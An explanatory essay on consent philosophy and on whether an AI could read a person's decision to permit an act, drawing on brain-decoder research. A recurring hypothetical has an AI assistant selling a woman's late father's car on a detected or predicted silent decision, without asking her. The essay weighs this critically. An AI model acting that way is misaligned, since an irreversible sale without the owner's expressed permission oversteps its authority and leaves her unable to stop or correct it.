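# Mind-reading for consent: can an AI read a person's intentions before acting for them, and would that count as permission?

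## What a consent-reading system would have to detect

A consent-reading system would be an AI that determines whether a person agrees to an action by detecting their state of mind instead of asking. It could use brain signals, or what the person does, writes and buys. So far the idea belongs mostly to philosophy. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagined a device that lights up when someone silently gives up a claim against another person's act, and asked whether the other person may then go ahead. Neuroscientists and developers of AI assistants work on parts of the same problem for other reasons. Neuroscientists translate brain activity into words and movements, while developers try to work out what users want without asking at every step.

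How well such a system could work depends on what it is meant to find. Consent means allowing somebody else to do something. "Agreement" is a looser word, because people also use it for liking an idea or planning to do something themselves.

### What consent does

Consent releases another person from a duty owed to the one who consents. In Renzo's opening example, a man late for his flight asks a friend to lend him her car, and she says yes. Before she agreed, he had a duty to her not to take it, and she had the matching right. Her consent waived that right and so ended his duty. Philosophers call the result a *pro tanto* permission, which means that taking the car no longer wrongs her in that respect. It may still be wrong overall, for instance if the trip is trivial and her family badly needs the car that week.

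Consent permits specific people to do specific things. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) gives the example of a patient who lets his doctor draw blood. He has not let anyone else put a needle in his arm, or let the doctor hug him. A machine that could detect only an agreeable mood would therefore miss most of what matters, which is who may act and what exactly they may do.

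People have reason to value this power because it lets them shape their lives without becoming victims of wrongdoing. Without consent, surgery would wrong the patient, and a neighbour who came in to water the plants would wrong the homeowner. The person who receives consent also needs a fair chance to know what his duties are. Renzo adds that someone may care about giving a permission without caring whether the other person uses it. For example, letting a friend borrow your car can be a gesture of friendship even if the friend never drives it.

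### When consent is valid

A yes is usually thought to count as valid consent only if the person has the capacity to decide, is informed, understands the information and agrees voluntarily. Medical ethics uses the phrase "informed consent" to cover all these conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* spells it out as informed, voluntary and decisionally capacitated consent.

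Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Millum and Bromwich describe a middle-aged man with early Alzheimer's disease that nobody has noticed. He agrees to a procedure without any idea what is going on. His doctor may be justified in proceeding, since she has every reason to take his word, but his consent is still invalid. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which most philosophers define roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless he consents.

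It is easy to confuse what the other party discloses with what the person understands. How much the person must understand is disputed. Many writers on medical ethics want patients to grasp the main risks and the purpose of a treatment. Millum and Bromwich require much less: the person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to.

Even a small failure in the last of those can have large effects. In one of their cases, Vincent agrees to "a needle" in his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for a blood test, but the biopsy needle is so much bigger that he would have refused it. His consent holds if he took the question to cover medical needles in general, but he has consented to nothing if he took it to cover only the thin kind while the doctor meant the thick one. He is equally willing in both cases, so whether he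 has consented depends on what he thought he was being asked.

Some of the conditions do not concern the consenter's mind. Millum and Bromwich compare two versions of a drug trial in which a patient, Miguel, hears about certain risks of an injection and agrees to have it. In one version, there are further risks that no scientist knows about, and his consent is valid. In the other, his doctor knows of a further risk and doesn't tell him, and his consent is invalid because her silence has given her control of his decision. Miguel's thoughts could be the same in both versions, in which case even a perfect brain scan could not show which consent was valid.

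Singh (2022) uses the same mixture of criteria in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, a proposal for software agents that act on people's behalf. A system might conceivably look for attention, mental fitness and true beliefs in the person, but it would have to check elsewhere for legal age, freedom from the other party's domination and that party's honesty. Singh also lists observability, which means consent has to be communicated, though philosophers have long disputed whether it must be.

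### Four states that a system might find

If the outside conditions are met and only the person's mind is in question, somebody might still mistake at least four things in it for agreement. A desire is a pull towards something. An intention is a commitment to do something oneself. A decision to permit is the mental act of waiving one's claim against a particular action by someone else. A considered preference is one that a person holds, or would hold, after informed reflection, though theories differ on what that reflection must include.

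Desire and intention are the most familiar pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out Michael Bratman's view that even a person's strongest desire need not commit her to acting on it, whereas an intention settles the matter for now and she builds other plans around it. Someone can long for a second glass of wine all evening without intending to pour it. Conversely, a man who intends to visit the dentist may honestly deny that he wants to go. Most philosophers of action would answer that he does want to, in the thin sense that he is moved to do it, though he has no appetite for it. A detector that responds to appetite would therefore miss his intention.

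Renzo imagines two devices, one that reveals a person's desires and one that lights up when a person waives a claim. The first could show that someone would like a nap, a pizza or a kiss. It would help with planning, because a man who learned that his friend would like to lend him her car could stop asking other people. But even if the device never made a mistake, he would still have to wait for her permission before taking the car, since she might decide not to authorise what she desires. A person can also permit what she does not desire, as when an owner lends her car but hopes her friend will take the train instead.

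An intention is normally about one's own action, while a permission is about someone else's. A woman who intends to paint her fence on Sunday has not allowed her neighbour to paint it on Saturday. She can also let him pick her apples without intending to do anything herself. So a device that detects that someone is about to reach for a glass has detected an intention, but no permission for anyone else to act. The distinction is not quite as clear as these cases suggest. Some philosophers think a person can intend that something be the case, whoever brings it about, and the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has argued that to consent is to intend the other person's act. Hurd's view does not easily fit an owner who lends her car but hopes that it stays in the drive.

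A smoker can serve for the pairs that remain:

- He wants a cigarette, though on reflection he would rather not smoke. On another day he has the same considered preference and feels no pull in either direction.
- Having concluded that he ought to quit, he decides to go on smoking anyway. That is intention against considered preference. He may equally hold the preference for years and never form a plan to act on it.
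- Out of politeness he lets a guest smoke in his kitchen, although on reflection he would rather keep the flat free of smoke. And he would prefer, if he ever thought about it, that his neighbour trim the hedge between their gardens. He has never thought about it, so he has permitted nothing.

If consent is a waiver, a system would have to detect the decision to permit. The other three states may be evidence that such a decision exists or is likely, and may bear on whether acting would benefit the person, but they do not release anyone from a duty.

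### Reading and prediction

A consent-reading system could gather evidence in two ways. It could record brain activity with electrodes or a scanner, then use a statistical model called a decoder to map the recording to words, movements or choices. A device that records brain activity this way and turns it into commands or text is called a brain-computer interface. The system could also use behaviour and records, such as tone of voice, messages, purchases and things the person said last year.

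Either route could use reading or prediction. Reading means detecting a state of mind from signs that the state itself produces at the time. Prediction means estimating what a person wants or would decide from general knowledge or past data. In an example Renzo takes from the philosopher Mollie Gerver, a hurricane threatens the porch of Katya's neighbour while he is abroad, and she can save it only by entering his property. People generally care about their porches, so she infers that he has waived his right against her coming in, or at least would like to. She is probably correct. But if he had decided on a whim not to waive it, she would draw the same inference, because her evidence doesn't depend on what he decided.

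The test for telling the two apart is whether the evidence would have been different if the person had just now decided the other way. Renzo requires that it would have been, for consent in the full sense, even if prediction turns out to be more accurate in the long run. On this view, respecting people's autonomy means responding to the decisions they have actually made, including odd and uncharacteristic ones, and being right on average is no substitute. A reader who cares mostly about how often people get what they want will find that hard to accept. Renzo does grant that Katya may well be permitted to prop up the porch, but that permission would rest on reasonable expectations in an emergency rather than on consent.

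Millum and Bromwich describe a case in which someone correctly predicts consent, but the other person still has a valid complaint. You ask for my car and promise a card game in return, and I say that I will think about it. You know me well, correctly predict that I will consent, and take the car. I am outraged, and "you were going to" is a poor defence. They use the case against the idea that consent is only a state of mind. The case is a strong objection to treating a prediction as consent, but it does not seem to refute that idea, because I have not decided anything when you take the car and so have no state of mind that could be called consent.

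Brain recordings and behaviour can each support either a reading or a prediction. Partners and old friends sometimes read a decision from each other's behaviour before anyone speaks. A brain recording could support a prediction if all it revealed was that people with this pattern tend to agree later. Most decoders also learn from past data, but that alone does not make their output a prediction, as long as the output changes when the person's state changes.

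### Ana's car

Ana has an AI assistant that manages her online sales. A buyer makes an offer for the car that belonged to her late father, and the offer expires in an hour. Ana is in a meeting, but the assistant can message her. The car's repair bill annoyed her this morning, but in spring she said she would keep the car. The car is hers alone, so nobody else has a say.

Assistants of this kind already exist. For one week, Anthropic's *Project Deal* had the company's Claude models trade for employees in its San Francisco office, partly to learn whether the models could figure out what people want. *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (ForkLog, 2026) reports that 69 employees took part and that Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell and at what price. Ana had no such interview about her car. The closest substitute is her remark in spring, which suggests that she doesn't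 want to sell it.

All four states could be present in Ana or absent, in almost any combination. She may want to be rid of the car at this moment. She may intend to advertise it herself next month. She may have decided to let the assistant accept an offer like this one. And after an evening with the family photographs she might prefer to keep it, or might find that she is ready to let it go. The assistant faces a string of questions:

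- Has Ana made any decision about a sale, or is there only irritation?
- If she has silently decided to allow it, does that already give the assistant permission?
- Could any instrument pick out such a decision from her brain activity, or from her messages and records?
- How much does a remark from spring count against a mood from this morning?
- What if a reading points to a sale and Ana, when asked, says no?
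- Who allowed the assistant to look into her state of mind in the first place?
- With an hour left, should it accept, send her a message, or let the offer lapse?

Mistakes are more serious here than with a loan. An owner can usually call off a loan, but Millum and Bromwich count transfers of property among the things a person cannot take back after validly consenting. They also discuss a borrower who asks for a lawn blower and gets a yes from an owner who heard "lawn mower". The borrower does nothing wrong by taking it. If he had been asking to own the blower, though, the owner would have had cause to ask for it back. By the same reasoning, an assistant that misread Ana in good faith might escape blame, but she would still have cause to ask the buyer to return her car, which may already be in another city.

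Suppose the assistant has the best evidence it could hope for, a reliable signal that Ana is willing to let the car go. She has not seen the offer. She may be picturing a sale in a few weeks, to someone who will look after the car, once she has cleared her father's things out of the boot. This buyer wants to collect it tonight and break it up for parts. The signal would be just as strong if she had read the terms, so it can't show whether she understands what she would be agreeing to.

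## Whether an unexpressed decision gives permission

Suppose Ana does see the offer for her father's car. She reads the terms on her phone during the meeting and decides to let the assistant accept. Then a colleague asks her a question, and she puts the phone away without typing anything. She now has the state of mind that a consent-reading system is meant to detect. May the assistant sell the car, or must it wait until she tells it to?

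On the mental-state view, her decision to permit the sale is already consent, whether or not anyone learns of it. On the communication view, she must also express the decision, or at least try to. The difference rarely matters in daily life, because people who want others to act on a permission have to tell them about it anyway. It would matter much more for a consent reader, because the machine could detect permission people have already given if the mental-state view is right, whereas on the communication view even a perfect machine might detect only that they are ready to give it.

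### Consent as a decision

Supporters of the mental-state view agree that consent happens in the mind but disagree about what it consists of. Hurd says it is an intention that the other person act. Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objects that, strictly speaking, nobody can intend someone else's action. He proposes that to consent is to waive one's right to object, or to accept without objection that someone crosses a boundary set by one's rights. Kimberly Ferzan describes consent as willed acquiescence, and Renzo sides with her and Alexander. Peter Westen also describes consent as acquiescence, though Manson (2016) points out in *Permissive consent* that Westen does not think this state changes anybody's duties by itself. Anyone who built a consent reader would have to choose among these accounts, since a detector of acquiescence might respond to a person who has merely stopped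 protesting.

The main argument for the view is based on autonomy. Hurd reasons that if consent matters because it expresses autonomy, and autonomy is the ability to change moral rights and duties at will, then consenting must be an exercise of the will. Ferzan concludes that respecting autonomy means letting people permit things simply by choosing to.

Hurd applies this view to an extreme case, a severely disabled person who cannot communicate at all. Hurd holds that she can still give consent that changes what others may do, even though nobody could ever know. Many people will see this as a refutation, because it would surely be wrong for anyone to attempt sexual contact with her. The mental-state theorist replies that her decision determines whether someone violates her consent, but that his blame depends on what he had reason to believe. A man who touched her without any evidence of consent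 would be blameworthy even if she happened to have consented. On this account, a patient tells her surgeon that she consents because the surgeon will not operate otherwise, and telling adds nothing to the permission. A consent reader could do a lot for the person in Hurd's example, since it would supply the missing evidence of her decision.

Alexander and Ferzan also compare consent with abandoning property. A traveller leaves her bag at the airport, can't be bothered to go back, and decides to give it up. Someone who then takes it does not wrong her, even though she has told nobody. Manson finds the comparison weak because abandonment gives up a right against everyone at once, while consent makes an exception for particular people and acts. That difference is real, but it doesn't obviously help the communication view, since a person can think about her neighbour and her apple tree as precisely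 as she can speak about them.

### Consent as communication

Tom Dougherty's *Yes Means Yes* (2015) compares consent with promising. Promising creates a duty for oneself and consent releases someone else from one, so one would expect the two to work in similar ways. Nobody can make a promise by silently resolving to keep it. Releasing someone from a promise also takes communication, and Dougherty asks why releasing someone from any other duty should be different. Communication gives both parties the same belief about what duties they have. When little is at stake, he relaxes the requirement that consent be communicated.

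Alexander, Hurd and Westen replied in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016). They are among those who think consent that nobody has heard of is as valid as consent given on request. In their view, what the other person knew affects only whether he is culpable.

Renzo thinks that neither comparison can settle the matter, because modelling consent on promising already assumes that it needs communication, and modelling it on abandonment assumes that it does not. There may also be a reason why consent and promising differ, since many philosophers believe that a promise binds only if the other person accepts it, while consent needs no acceptance. The autonomy argument cannot show on its own that consent works like abandonment, because Ferzan traces the power to promise to autonomy as well.

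A better argument for communication starts from what people want consent to do for them. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, imagines a married couple, Mary and Ted. Ted does not believe he needs Mary's consent to have sex with her, but Mary can put up a protective barrier by an act of will, so he can never touch her unless she allows it. Healey adds that she can also control whether his touching her would wrong her. Mary has all the control that autonomy could require, yet something is clearly very wrong with the marriage, because Ted is not guided by her consent and they cannot share the understanding that he is.

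Healey argues that Mary's interest in respect must help to shape the rules of consent, because Ted can stop being disrespectful only by letting her consent guide him. This answers the possible objection that Ted's disrespect is a separate complaint from lack of consent. Healey derives a publicity condition from this argument. Both parties must be able to observe an act of consent, and both must know that they can. Healey compares it to traffic lights that two people can see clearly, each knowing that the other sees them too.

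The condition does not require words. Healey mentions futuristic brain scanners as a possible case in which consent is public between two people though neither has communicated it, but leaves the question open. The argument is mainly about friends and lovers, and Healey grants that it may apply less well to arm's-length business. Ana's sale to a stranger is arm's-length business, but her dealings with an assistant that knows her affairs may not be.

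### Trying to communicate

The philosopher Victor Tadros holds that consent requires an attempt to communicate, but doesn't require the other person to understand the message. If it did, people could lose control over their consent through bad luck. A friend might not be listening when you say he can borrow your bike, or your email might land in his spam folder. Tadros argues that an attempt is still necessary because of how duties work. Duties constrain how people deliberate, so someone with a duty not to take a car may not treat taking it as an option. To consent is to carry out an intention to lift that constraint from the other person's deliberation. But people can't change how someone else deliberates without communicating with them, and they can't intend what they believe is impossible. Anyone who intends to consent must therefore at least try to communicate. Tadros finds it incoherent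 to claim to consent while intending to keep it secret.

Renzo replies that consenting while planning to hide it may well be incoherent, but most people who have not spoken yet are not hiding anything. Their consent could be complete before they try to tell anyone. He also denies that consent always aims at the other person's deliberation, and offers a case about an estranged son, discussed below.

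Manson reaches a conclusion close to Tadros's by analysing commands. Telling a friend with an open umbrella that the rain has stopped gives the friend a reason to close it, but only by drawing attention to a fact. When a colonel orders an attack, by contrast, the soldiers acquire a duty because the colonel intends to give them one and intends them to recognise this. If the colonel accidentally sends a prepared message reading "attack now", the colonel has given no order, though soldiers who obey the message are not to blame.

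Calling off an attack works the same way as ordering one, and it lifts a duty, as consent does. Manson infers that someone who consents must also intend the act to be recognised as consent, even if it never is. A woman who leaves a note saying that a friend may ride her motorcycle has consented even if he never finds it. But she cannot consent just by deciding to, just as someone who silently decides to back a horse has not yet placed a bet.

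The mental-state theorist can reply that a silent decision changes what the other person has reason to do, even before he knows about it. Manson accepts that this sometimes happens. If a believer privately loses her faith, a remark that would have wronged her by insulting it may no longer do so. But he denies that she has used a power over other people's duties. His concession still seems to weaken his position, because if a hidden change of mind can stop a remark from wronging someone in this way, a hidden waiver could perhaps do the same for taking a car. The dispute would then be largely about whether to call this "consent".

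One of Manson's examples shows what is special about the power to consent. A patient signs a consent form, and her surgeon thanks her and promises to take it into account when deciding whether it is permissible to treat her. The surgeon has misunderstood, because the patient has the final say on that point. An AI that treated a person's decision as one more piece of data to weigh would make the same mistake, however accurately it had read the decision.

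The arguments of both Tadros and Manson seem to leave room for a consent reader that people use on purpose to give permission. Manson asks how a person can intend others to recognise her act if she does nothing that would let them recognise it. If she knows that a reader is running, deciding does let them recognise it. She can direct a thought at the machine as she would direct a nod at a waiter. Tadros even allows that someone who wrongly believed herself telepathic could consent by thought alone. Their arguments do count against a machine that detects a decision the person has not addressed to anyone, which is the sort of machine Renzo imagines.

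### The device that lights up

Renzo's first device, described in the previous section, detects only desires, so its readings don't give permission. His second device shows when someone forms the mental state of waiving her claim against your taking her car or kissing her. He stipulates that everyone is connected to it, whether or not they want to be. If they had plugged themselves in, a critic could say that plugging in was their way of communicating.

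Now the light comes on, and you have been watching it conscientiously. The owner of the car has not spoken or tried to. Renzo sees no clear reason why it would be wrong to take the car. On his view, her decision authorises you, and if she went on to say "you can have it", her words would only assure you that you had read the signal correctly. He accuses some critics of the mental-state view, including Millum and Bromwich, of confusing the two devices. They point out that knowing someone's desires gives no permission, which is true but concerns the first device.

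The lamp is evidence of the owner's decision, but she has sent no message. Renzo follows the philosopher Paul Grice, for whom communication is cooperative, meaning that speaker and listener each intend the other to take what they do in a certain way. Sweat shows that a person is hot, but nobody sweats in order to tell people about the temperature. The lamp communicates her consent only in the same loose sense.

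Others will worry that people would make too many mistakes if they acted before anyone spoke. Renzo replies that this worry assumes words matter because they reveal what a person has decided, which is what his own mental-state view claims. His reply answers critics who value speech as evidence, but not Manson, who thinks an overt act creates consent rather than reporting it, or Healey, who thinks both people need to know what is permitted.

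Renzo's view differs from the older mental-state view, however. For consent in the full sense, which he calls "ideal", he requires a decision, a sign of it, and a recipient who responds to that sign. The last two conditions exclude acting on a prediction, which a later section covers. When the decision exists but the recipient takes no notice of it, he calls the consent "defective".

### The estranged son

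In the case behind that distinction, a parent watches through a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot reach him, and does not want to be his victim or see him become a thief, so the parent silently waives the claim to the money. When the police catch the son, the parent can honestly say that he was not stealing.

Renzo admits that intuitions about this case will differ. He argues that people have the power to consent because it helps them shape their lives, and that the parent has more control if the power works in this case. Without it, the parent would be at the son's mercy. He also distinguishes the parent's decision from forgiveness, because it prevents the wrong from happening. The bishop in *Les Misérables* can forgive Jean Valjean only after the silver has gone.

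Still, something is wrong when the parent adjusts the permission to what the son is about to do anyway. People usually hope that others will adjust their behaviour to what they have permitted. Renzo compares the parent to a general who sees that his enraged troops are about to charge and quickly orders the attack to save face. The order is binding, but it doesn't guide what the troops do.

Defective consent waives the parent's claim, so the parent can no longer complain of having been robbed, though the son has still shown disrespect by not asking. The son also faces moral demands that the parent has no right to enforce. He may owe an apology, amends or at least an explanation, and perhaps he ought to give the money back. Older mental-state theories would attribute all this to his culpability, since he meant to take the money without permission. Renzo replies with a variation in which the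 son needs the money to avert some moral tragedy and so is not culpable. The son still ought to explain himself, and culpability can't account for that.

Dougherty has suggested a different explanation, that people have a separate duty to check whether they have consent. Renzo rejects this because he regards responding to the other person's decision as part of the original duty, not an extra precaution. It is hard to choose between the two explanations from this case alone. A duty to check could also leave something to explain when an emergency overrides it, without dividing consent into two kinds.

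The distinction is useful for judging software. Suppose the assistant accepts the offer because the price is good, without consulting a reader, and Ana happens to have decided a minute earlier to accept it. For Renzo, the sale does not violate her consent. But her decision played no part in the sale, and she is owed an explanation of how the car came to be sold, even if she is pleased with the price.

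### Who else can see the light

Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, asks what consent does for the recipient, the person it permits to act. She first imagines a world without consent, where an operation is permissible if the patient stably and autonomously desires it. Arnold asks Beth for surgery that he doesn't strictly need but would probably improve his life. Beth is willing to help, but people often misjudge their own desires, and Arnold may discover halfway through that he did not want the operation. He may also be insincere. If she operates and he did not truly want it, she seriously wrongs him and owes him compensation. She could reasonably decline, and then Arnold cannot have the surgery.

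Consent solves this by letting Arnold take on the risk himself. But if valid consent depended on a hidden mental state, Beth would still have the problem, because Arnold could sign every form without being in that state. Bolinger concludes that consent must be observable, and that communicating it is normally enough to give permission even when the inner decision is missing. Bystanders also need to be able to observe consent. If someone walks off with your mug, they have some reason to help you get it back, unless you agreed to lend it.

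This poses only a limited threat to Renzo's device, because Bolinger's argument shows that a hidden state cannot be necessary for permission, not that it can never be sufficient. Bolinger expressly leaves open whether consent can arise without communication. If the lights are reliable, the state is not hidden from the recipient anyway, so Beth could look at the lamp and operate with a clear conscience.

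Permission is harder to prove to bystanders. A neighbour who sees a stranger drive away in Ana's car cannot tell a sale from a theft unless he can also see the light or a record he has reason to trust. Bolinger accepts that two people can have private signals that change what they owe each other, but holds that the law should assume there was no permission where the wider community cannot verify the signal. A mind-reader whose output only one party could inspect might therefore establish moral permission that no court should recognise.

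Bolinger also requires that people in the community generally know what a signal of consent means and can avoid giving it without undue burden. People can't easily keep an idea out of their heads the way they can keep a hand down at an auction, so a society could hardly hold them to whatever thoughts a scanner picked up. The perfect device avoids this problem because it responds only to a real waiver, but an imperfect device would still face it.

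One of Bolinger's cases shows who would be responsible for the errors of an imperfect reader. A nurse hands a doctor a consent form and says he saw the patient sign it, but there has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. If the doctor operates, she is blameless, but she still wrongs the patient and owes compensation, because the patient did nothing to cause the mistake. A faulty light would mislead the assistant as the form misled the doctor. If the assistant sold Ana's car on a false reading, the sale might be excused because anyone would have trusted the reader, but Ana should not bear the cost.

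### Deciding when to speak

Renzo says he understands why people value control over whether others wrong them, but not why they should value being the one who announces what they decided, except that they usually know it best. Announcing it seems to matter for other reasons too. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to let her sister use her cottage in August, and plans to tell her at a birthday dinner on Saturday. The sister's device lights up on Monday evening, and by Tuesday the sister has invited friends. The device has at least spoiled a present, because it is hard to make a gesture of friendship when the other person has already learned of it from a device.

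Renzo could answer that a spoiled surprise is a different kind of loss, which leaves the permission intact. But people also use the time between deciding and speaking to reconsider, and sometimes they drop the decision. Renzo considers a version of this point and replies that a person can also change her mind just after she has spoken. That is true, but she then knows that others may act and that she must hurry if she wants to take it back. Someone whose decision has shown up on a device may not know this. She loses control over when others may start to rely on her, which looks like the kind of control Renzo thinks consent exists to provide.

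The best way to save his argument is probably to say that on Monday the sister with the cottage may only have formed an intention to give permission on Saturday. In that case she has waived nothing yet, and a perfect device would stay dark. Many everyday decisions may be like this, because people are used to thinking that permission begins when they tell the other person. If Ana put her phone away thinking that she would tell the assistant "yes" after the meeting, she has decided what to say, but there may be no waiver for a machine to detect. The device would then light up much less often than the thought experiment suggests.

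### When only the machine knows

In the thought experiment everybody knows about the lights. A working system could easily be different. Suppose that Ana really has waived her claim, that the assistant alone can see the sign, and that she has no idea it is looking. (Whether it may look at all is a separate matter, for the section on mental privacy.)

On Tadros's and Manson's accounts, she has not consented, because she has addressed nobody. Healey's publicity condition is not met either, because it requires both parties to know that they can both observe the act. On Renzo's account, this could be ideal consent. He doubts that each side needs to know what the other knows, and thinks it is probably enough that the recipient knows of the decision. The buyer does not need to see the light himself if the assistant passes on a yes only when it is on.

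That result fits poorly with Renzo's explanation of why ideal consent is better than defective consent. He wants people to be able to use consent to guide what others do. Ana's decision guides the assistant, but she can't use it for that purpose because she doesn't know that anyone is following it. She might promise the car to a cousin an hour after the assistant has sold it. If she changed her mind before the sale went through, a perfect reader would register the change, but she doesn't know that a sale is under way. If she later denied having decided anything, the only evidence against her would be a record held by the system that sold the car.

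Her silent decision may still have released the assistant from its duty. But these points suggest that someone building a consent reader needs to know more than whether the mental-state view is correct. Even if a decision alone can release someone from a duty, the person who made it has a strong interest in knowing that others have seen it. Telling her would meet much of that interest and give her the chance to say no.

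Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, argues that mental states and behaviour can each change what is permissible independently, depending on the context. If touching someone against her wishes wrongs her, then touching her without sufficient evidence of her wishes risks wronging her, and imposing a serious risk of that kind is normally forbidden in itself. Outward signals reduce this risk, so an AI that could read people's wishes perfectly would remove one of the main reasons for requiring a signal. But Keiser also holds that in some contexts a mental state gives permission only if the person has expressed it.

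The table applies each position to a perfect consent reader. In the third column, the person has decided to permit the act but does not know that anyone is reading her. In the fourth, she knows about the reader and makes her decision so that the reader will see it. Several entries are inferences, since most of these philosophers were not writing about such machines.

| Position | What consent requires | She does not know about the reader | She decides so that the reader will show it |
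|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, Ferzan | A decision to permit | She has consented; the light only reveals it | She has consented, as before |
| Renzo | A decision; for ideal consent, also a sign to which the recipient responds | Ideal consent if the recipient acts on the light, defective if he ignores it | The same |
| Dougherty | A decision that the person communicates | No consent, except perhaps when little is at stake | Probably consent, since she uses the reader to communicate |
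| Tadros | An attempt to communicate | No consent | Consent, even if nobody looks at the light |
| Manson | An act aimed at being recognised as giving permission | No consent | Arguably consent, if directing a thought at the reader counts as such an act |
| Healey | At least in close relationships, an act that both can observe and know they can | The publicity condition fails; less clear in arm's-length dealings | Possibly consent; Healey leaves the question open |
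| Bolinger | Either a basic act of consent, whose nature stays open, or communication that others can observe | Depends on the basic act; bystanders cannot verify it | Consent, if people generally know what the signal means and can easily avoid giving it |
| Keiser | A mental state or behaviour, depending on the context | Permission in some contexts and not in others | A stronger case for permission, since she has both decided and signalled |

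## Reading intentions from brain activity

Unlike the error-free consent reader in the table above, real brain-reading devices make many mistakes, and nobody designed them to detect consent. Their makers mostly want to help people who have lost their speech or the use of their hands, by working out which words or movements they are trying to produce. These users want the device to understand them and spend hours training it. Reading Ana's decision about her father's car while she sits in a meeting with her phone put away would be much harder.

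### How a decoder works

Researchers train a decoder on recordings of brain activity, each labelled with what the person was doing at the time. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) collected such recordings from people with severe speech loss. Participants imagined saying a sentence shown on a screen while implanted electrodes recorded their brain activity, and that sentence served as the label.

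The electrodes sat mainly in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. Every 10 or 20 milliseconds, a computer measured the power of the signal at each electrode and counted how often the voltage crossed a threshold, a rough measure of how active the nearby neurons were. A neural network learned to turn these measurements into phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. With each labelled sentence, training adjusted the network to give the correct sounds a higher probability. The researchers could not know exactly when a participant had imagined each sound, so they used a method that needs only the order of the sounds.

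The trained network outputs a probability for each phoneme at each moment. It might give 60% to "b", 30% to "p" and the rest to other sounds. A language model, a statistical model of which words tend to follow which in a large collection of text, then helps to find the most probable sentence. Roughly speaking, the system looks for the words that give the highest value of

P(signals | words) × P(words)

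The left-hand factor measures how well the words fit the brain activity. The right-hand factor measures how common that sequence of words is in ordinary text, and it is the same no matter who is thinking.

A decoder that combines brain signals with a language model can supply words that a person never thought. Suppose Ana imagines saying "I can't sell it", but the signal for the "t" in "can't" is weak. From the signals alone, her sentence is one and a half times as probable as "I can sell it". If "I can sell it" is four times as common in the text that the language model learned from, the system will print that instead. The numbers are invented, but such systems do this kind of arithmetic. The wrong sentence will look as fluent as the right one, so a reader cannot tell which words came from Ana's brain and which from patterns in other people's writing. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental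 Privacy*, compares decoding to translation, or to a trained reader making out unfamiliar handwriting.

A decoder can also output only what is on its list. In one experiment, Kunz and colleagues had a program classify brain recordings as one of seven words. If that program were given a recording of someone thinking about lunch, it would still output one of the seven. A consent decoder with only the outputs "permits" and "refuses" would produce an answer about Ana even if she had decided nothing. Its makers could add an output for "no decision", but they would then need labelled examples of that too.

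Researchers usually report a word error rate. This is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. Every word counts equally. If Ana thinks "do not let them have the car" and the system prints "do let them have the car", the error rate is only 14%, or one word in seven, but the sentence now gives the opposite instruction.

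### Imagined sentences

The four participants, whom the researchers call T12, T15, T16 and T17, belonged to BrainGate2, a clinical trial of implanted brain-computer interfaces. T16 had suffered a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she joined. The other three had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. T17 depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes. The rest could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand them.

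The researchers first tested the seven single words, which participants tried to say, mouthed, imagined in three ways, listened to and read silently. In three of the four participants, one small area low in the motor cortex carried enough information to identify the words better than chance in all seven conditions. When T12 imagined moving her mouth to say the words, the program identified 72.6% of them, compared with 97.9% when she tried to speak. For T16, it identified more of the words she only heard (92.1%) than of the words she tried to say (80.0%).

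That result for T16 is a problem for anyone hoping to find decisions in this part of the brain. If a colleague in Ana's meeting said "sell", the word might show up in her motor cortex because she had heard it. The same word produced similar patterns whether a participant said it, imagined it, heard it or read it, and the imagined pattern looked mostly like a weaker version of the spoken one.

For whole sentences, the researchers trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined speech and older recordings of attempted speech. Three participants imagined sentences at their own pace while the system decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, which is enough for ordinary conversation, error rates ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions with T15 and T16. The large-vocabulary tests used only 15 to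 29 sentences each, so the true rates could be quite different.

The results are impressive, and the participants liked the method because imagining speech tired them less than attempting it. But even the lowest error rate, 14%, is the rate at which Ana's sentence lost its "not". The output was also easy to check because the researchers had chosen the sentences the participants imagined, and nobody has such a script for a person's own thoughts.

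In everyday use, the person has to check the decoder's output. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes how T15 used a speech decoder on his own almost daily from the 281st day after his operation. The decoder computed phoneme probabilities every 80 milliseconds and showed him each word as it came. He rated the accuracy of each sentence and could correct mistakes with his eyes or a cursor he controlled with his brain. He could recognize errors because he knew what he had been trying to say. A system that read silent decisions without the person's knowledge would have no such check.

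### Thinking without being told to

Experiments in which nobody told the participants to use inner speech are more relevant to Ana, because she is not reading sentences off a screen. In one, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up, and had to remember them and then move a joystick in those directions. Many people do this by repeating the directions in their heads. Simple decoders that compared pairs of sequences could identify the arrow in each position better than chance, using activity from the speech area of T12's motor cortex.

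To test whether the decoders were picking up her plan to move her hand, the researchers used a single arrow, which takes no effort to remember, and a drawing of three connected lines, which people tend to remember as a picture. The hand movements were similar, but the decoders did no better than chance. When the researchers later asked T12 to memorise arrows either in words or as an image, the signal was stronger with words. T16's results were similar but weaker, and appeared only once she began to move.

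The counting task shows how much can depend on the language model. T15 and T16 looked at a grid of coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 shapes of one kind. When the researchers used a language model that could output only numbers, the decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial. Numbers decoded the same way from recordings of imagined sentences did not. With the ordinary large-vocabulary model, however, the system produced on average only 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, although both were counting to at least ten. The decoded output would therefore have revealed very little about the counting to someone who did not already know to look for it.

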